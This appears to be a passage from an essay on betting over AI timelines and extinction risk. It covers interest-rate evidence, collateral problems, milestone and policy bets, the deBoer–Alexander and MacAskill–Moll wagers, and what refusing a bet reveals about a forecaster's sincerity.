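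Extinction risk can be compared with interest rates in the same way. A 50% chance of extinction over the term of Grilo's bet is about 17% a year, and a lender who believed that would need 21% interest to break even. If December's ten-year rate compensated investors only for extinction risk, and not for growth or impatience, they would be putting that risk at about 25% over ten years. Their actual estimate is presumably far lower, since they also want a return for those other reasons.

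It is less clear that AI progress pushes interest rates up at all. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, mainly when the release had brought forward Metaculus forecasts of AGI. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities.

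Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied estimates of the real interest rate that investors expect in the long run, which have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day windows around AI releases, these estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

The releases may have led investors to expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth. For example, the gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save a large share of their income, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, low rates are weaker evidence for long timelines than they seemed in 2023, because good news about AI can lower rates as well as raise them.

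High rates are just as hard to interpret. Investors quoted by Robertson attribute much of this year's rise to borrowing by technology companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. A company that borrows to build data centres may expect good profits without expecting anything like 30% growth.

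The bond market reflects what investors believe on the whole. Millions of people would have to change how much they save before rates moved noticeably, so no one can tell from low rates whether a particular forecaster is sincere.

### Will the sceptic get the money back?

If the sceptic pays first, the forecaster doesn't have to collect winnings after a catastrophe, but the sceptic is making an unsecured loan to someone who thinks the world may soon end. Grilo would otherwise have kept his €10,000 in global shares, which he expected to grow by 5% a year after inflation, or by a factor of 1.20 over the term. Full repayment would double the money, so to match that return he needed to recover at least 1.20/2, or 60%, of what Colbourn owed him, and he expected to recover 90%.

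A sceptic who pays first needs the forecaster to save enough to repay the money, but a forecaster who acts on a belief in imminent doom will have spent it, and perhaps everything else, by the due date. One commenter on Grilo's post was wary of these bets because they thought it would be irrational for such a person to have any money left.

The forecaster might also be able to repay but prefer to spend the money on preventing extinction. Grilo considered this risk, but expected the world in 2027 to look much as it did in 2024, so that Colbourn would be no more worried than before and would pay. Colbourn rejected defaulting, even for someone more than 90% sure of doom, and blamed that kind of short-term thinking for creating the danger.

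Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake, but he recognised that strangers might not accept that. The alternatives all had drawbacks:

- **His house.** He had been told that a contract with the house as collateral would probably not be enforceable. Another forum user warned that a court might see the deal as an ordinary mortgage, which would have to comply with lending rules and might charge too much interest.
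- **Escrow.** Both sides would have to trust whoever held the funds, and Colbourn could not use them in the meantime.
- **A crypto smart contract.** A program would pay out automatically, but Colbourn would have to deposit much more than he owed, in case the price of the deposit collapsed.

Escrow and smart contracts protect the sceptic by locking up the forecaster's money, which removes the forecaster's reason to bet. A house is better collateral in this respect because the owner can still live in it or rent it out. bruce's gift deed instead sets out the repayment as a legally drafted conditional gift. bruce published a template because doubts about enforcement were holding back similar deals, but warned that it guaranteed nothing.

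### Bets that do not require a catastrophe

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that people who fear extinction should bet on policies that would make survival more likely. They could bet that the United States will impose a moratorium on data centres before 2030, or that it will sign a meaningful agreement on advanced AI with China. They would then win money when they are more likely to live long enough to enjoy it, and lose money when it would probably be of less use to them.

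Suppose a forecaster thinks a moratorium is 20% likely and values a dollar twice as much if it passes. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth buying at any price up to 33 cents, where the expected gain (0.2 × 2 × 0.67) about equals the expected loss (0.8 × 0.33). Other bettors would see someone paying 33 cents for a 20% chance of $1 and might conclude that the forecaster was overconfident about politics.

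The bet would not test timelines directly either, since someone who thinks AGI is far off may have no view on whether a moratorium will pass. One commenter on Lermen's proposal doubted that money would always be more useful after a policy success. For a donor trying to reduce the risk, money might be most useful if the policy narrowly passed or failed, and much less useful after a complete victory or a hopeless defeat.

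Ryan Greenblatt's counter-offer to Grilo in 2025 kept the upfront payment but made the bet depend on a milestone in AI capabilities instead of extinction. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately, and Greenblatt would send back $75,000 if AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer, as that job existed in 2025, by 2031. He chose a milestone that he expected to come before it was too late for people to intervene.

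Greenblatt arrived at the $75,000 by adding a fifth to the original sum and then about five and a half years of interest at 4.5%. He could earn the same interest on the money while he holds it, so losing really costs him only the extra fifth. He breaks even when the chance that he has to repay, multiplied by 1.2, equals 1. That is a 5/6 chance of repaying, so he needs only a 1/6 chance that AI will reach the milestone.

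The objection about locked-up money is much weaker here. Greenblatt could put the $50,000 in safe bonds and have about $64,000 by the deadline. If AI reached the milestone, he would keep all of it, probably in a world where he was alive and money still had some use. A bank would want its loan repaid in that world, so the clause cancelling Greenblatt's debt is worth something to him, which it wouldn't be in a bet on extinction.

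Grilo declined partly because $50,000 was a large share of his savings and partly because he wanted a higher interest rate than 4.5%. He thought shares might return around 10% a year over the next five years. At that rate his $50,000 would grow to about $84,000 by the deadline, so he would be worse off with Greenblatt's $75,000 even if he were certain to win.

Grilo also agreed with much of the forecast. He expected AI to automate most software engineering by 2031, though he thought near-complete automation was much less likely than Greenblatt did. He mainly doubted that it would cause explosive economic growth, and asked whether Greenblatt instead expected much higher unemployment in 2027.

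## Does declining a bet show that a forecaster does not believe the forecast?

Grilo says people who refuse these bets probably "do not actually believe in short AI timelines", but he appears to allow one exception. A comment in his usual terms, posted under the EA Forum's copy of Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, says betting doesn't work for people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, and calls that view super extreme. But a forecaster can have good reason to refuse without being nearly certain. Someone who values a dollar half as much after a win as after a loss needs at least a 67% chance of winning for an even-money bet to be worth taking.

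A refusal is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that insincere forecasters refuse more often than sincere ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

P(sincere, given a refusal) = P(sincere) × P(refusal if sincere) / P(refusal)

Suppose an observer starts out 80% sure that a forecaster believes their own forecast. This figure and the others in this table are made up for illustration.

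| Offer | Sincere forecasters who decline | Insincere forecasters who decline | Chance of sincerity after a refusal | Chance of sincerity after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattractive to almost everyone | 95% | 99% | 79% | 95% |
| Designed to suit a sincere forecaster | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

Refusing the first offer lowers by one percentage point the probability an observer should assign to the forecaster being sincere. The second offer is a better test, because half of sincere forecasters would accept it.

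Grilo was drawing a conclusion about people in general, and many refusals should be stronger evidence than one. With the first offer, though, even many refusals are weak evidence. Twenty independent offers would all fail about 42% of the time if 80% of forecasters are sincere, and about 70% of the time if only 20% are. Many of Grilo's invitations also got no answer, which is weaker evidence than a refusal because some of the people he tagged may never have seen them.

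### Reasons unrelated to the value of the winnings

Grilo's offer depended on a Metaculus question about how long superintelligent AI will take to arrive after "weak AGI". One commenter would not bet large sums on it because the definition of weak AGI was too loose. Superintelligence might arrive and the question still have no clear answer, because people disagreed about when weak AGI had arrived. Grilo replied that he needed only the date superintelligence arrived, and that an ambiguous resolution would cancel the bet, which he considered a neutral outcome.

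I think the commenter had the stronger argument. The forecaster pays if the question is still open at the end of 2028, so an ambiguity that appears only when superintelligence arrives can cancel a win but not a loss. If a forecaster thinks superintelligence by the deadline is 60% likely, cancelling a fifth of the wins would cut the expected profit from 20% of the stake to 8%.

Agreeing on better terms takes time, and the stakes are often too small to justify it. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes about a month of negotiation with Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the economy has changed dramatically enough, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. In a bet with $100 on each side, a forecaster who is 60% sure of winning expects to make $20, which is little compensation for an evening spent arguing about definitions.

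Forecasters who like betting can also have reasons to decline another bet on the same event. In a post about the reception of its *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said that most of the bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The team said it could bet on that only so many times "before it gets boring", and asked for bets on other things, such as what would happen if the explosion did occur. Repeated bets also add financial risk. Ten $10,000 bets on one event carry the same risk as a single $100,000 bet, so a forecaster might sensibly accept the first and refuse the tenth.

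### Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander

deBoer's February 2026 offer to Alexander is a good test of Grilo's inference because Alexander later published a detailed forecast. The stake was $5,000, according to the passage a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, and deBoer had to be right about all 17 of his conditions for a "normal" economy.

The terms on Manifold cover share prices, profits, wages and inequality, as well as the limits on unemployment, output and productivity. For instance, the S&P 500 must be no more than 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level, and employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35%.

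Traders disagreed about whether the clause on occupations meant the 23 broad official groups or narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. One critic of the wager refused to bet on it, objecting that deBoer could win after a period of unprecedented growth and that Alexander could win because one small occupation had collapsed.

TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten instead. deBoer saw this as a familiar retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, but the summary gives only his side of the exchange. deBoer was also annoyed by job-loss predictions from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but Alexander's reluctance doesn't show whether Amodei is sincere.

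Alexander published his own forecast in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or international pause. Linear interpolation between his 2027 and 2034 figures gives a chance of just under 30% by deBoer's deadline.

He also expects a delay between AI that could do these jobs and AI that does half of them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. In the path he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

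If the stakes were equal, Alexander needed a 50% chance that at least one condition would fail. His figures for AGI and its spread imply a much lower chance of mass automation by early 2029. Some conditions could fail without mass automation, but even the Manifold price, which gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning, implied only 39% for Alexander. The economist Arnold Kling also gave deBoer about 60% over three years, but in *AI and the Economy* he expected many of the benchmarks to fall within six or eight years. Someone with Alexander's stated views should want a longer bet.

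Alexander published the forecast four months after deBoer's offer, so he could in theory have adjusted it to justify declining. But he points to earlier statements, including one that there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". Still, deBoer had some reason to expect more confidence from him. Alexander had put his name to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and many readers took it as a prediction.

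Alexander may also have had little interest in the money. A commenter on Kling's blog pointed out that if Alexander owns shares, being right about AI would already earn him far more than $5,000.

Readers tried again to bet with Alexander after the June forecast. One offered to stake $3,000 against his $1,000 that employment in knowledge work would not be collapsing by the end of 2027, reasoning that a 25% chance of AGI by then made 3:1 odds fair. Others objected that this ignored the delay between AGI and its effect on jobs. Alexander gave a 25% chance to AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance to a delay of under three years. Multiplied together, these give about a 6% chance that half of knowledge jobs will be automated by 2030 by that route. In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Alexander questioned whether employment would collapse even with AGI, and said he would probably take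 another reader's bet instead because it offered better odds.

### Forecasters who do bet

The *AI 2027* team invited sceptics to challenge them and received many offers to bet. When the AI Futures Project reported on these offers, it had confirmed two bets. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. This bet tests short timelines directly, because the team can expect a profit only if the chance of reaching the milestone by then is above 50%. However, a $100 stake is too small to show much about the team's conviction.

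The researcher Jan Kulveit bet the *AI 2027* team that its forecast would prove less accurate than an older one by Daniel Kokotajlo, judged as of April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the team breaks even with only an 11% chance of winning. In a post about the bet, the writer joked that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan", which, taken literally, means the writer thought the team's chance was below 11%. A commenter under deBoer's offer described another bet with the team, that US growth would not average more than 20% a year over any five-year period ending by 2030.

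A much larger bet followed in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed to on the platform X. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive growth in the United States, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 each against Albanie and Cohen. Marginal Revolution reported the bet in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

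The fast-growth side wins if real output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. Measuring from the peak means a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. Moll and MacAskill also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

The fast-growth side stakes $60,000 to win $240,000, so it needs a 20% chance of winning (60,000/300,000) to break even if money is worth as much after a win as after a loss. If money is worth half as much after a win, the required chance rises to 33%, and if it is worth a hundredth as much, to 96%. Unless all three are extremely confident of explosive growth or had other reasons to bet, they must expect money to keep much of its value.

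The bet settles as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, which limits how much value the winnings lose. The average American may then be only 15% richer than at the last peak. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to wealth, it would still be worth about 87% as much as before, which raises the break-even probability only to 22%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so he presumably expects such charities to have useful work left then.

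The bet therefore counts against the claim that any wager on transformative AI must pay out in worthless money. We can't infer from it what a dollar would be worth after superintelligence, which might come years after the first 15% jump or only months. The bet also doesn't show that the three have short timelines, because someone who thinks explosive growth by 2033 is 25% likely would find the terms attractive even though they would probably lose.

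### Sceptics hesitate too

One EA Forum author put the chance of near-term AGI below 0.05% but still had reservations about betting on it, citing the legality of the bet, the difficulty of getting paid and the risk that a judge would decide it wrongly.

The risk of a wrong ruling matters most for someone so confident. For a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at 0.05%, risking $1,000 to win $1 has a positive expected value, because the expected loss is only 50 cents. But if there is also a 1% chance that the judge wrongly declares that AGI has arrived, the expected loss rises to about $10. The sceptic should then refuse, although their view of AI has not changed. At even odds the same error would hardly matter, so refusing an even-money bet would need another explanation.

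Grilo himself turned down Greenblatt's counter-offer, partly because the sum was too large a share of his savings. Nobody would conclude from this that he secretly expects AGI soon. It is equally unfair to conclude that forecasters disbelieve their own short timelines when they decline a bet because of their finances or the terms, at least until they have turned down an offer that meets their objections.

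### Why people accept

Accepting a bet looks like better evidence, and in the illustrative table it raises the chance that the forecaster is sincere to 95% or more. Those figures depend on the assumption that insincere people almost never accept. If publicity led 4% of them to take the first offer instead of 1%, while sincere forecasters still accepted 5% of the time, an acceptance would raise the observer's estimate of sincerity from 80% to only 83%.

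Manheim described his unemployment bet with Grilo as close to fair. If so, he probably put his chance of winning near the break-even point of one third, so his acceptance shows little confidence that AI will cause mass unemployment.

Commenters complained that motives like Colbourn's wish to make a public point keep a bet from showing what the bettor believes. Such motives certainly make the odds a poor guide to his probability of extinction, but they cast less doubt on his sincerity, because it would be strange for someone to promise to repay €20,000 in order to warn people about a danger he didn't believe in.

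The economist Alex Tabarrok, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, has called a bet "a tax on bullshit" because it makes careless claims cost money. Loose talk is common even among people who like forecasting. Sempere (2023), in *Use of “I’d bet” on the EA Forum is mostly metaphorical*, searched the forum's latest 5,000 comments and found 29 that used the word "bet", mostly as a figure of speech.

Readers of deBoer's offer argued over the same idea. One valued the written conditions, which stop either side from later claiming to have meant something else, and didn't care whether any money changed hands. Another expected endless quibbling over definitions. A third thought the betting norm came from traders, who bet all day, so a sudden reluctance to bet is suspicious among them. This reader saw no reason to impose the norm on everyone else. I find this persuasive about refusals, because the less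 often someone bets on anything, the less we learn when they turn down a bet on AGI.

Noah Smith, another economist, has argued that even accepting a bet need not reveal what someone believes. One reason is that a bet can offset a risk the person already has. Suppose someone thinks AGI by 2029 is 60% likely and keeps most of their savings in AI shares. Betting on AGI would increase their gains if it arrives and their losses if it doesn't. They might prefer to take Grilo's side and bet against AGI, even at slightly unfavourable odds, because that bet would pay them when their shares had done badly.
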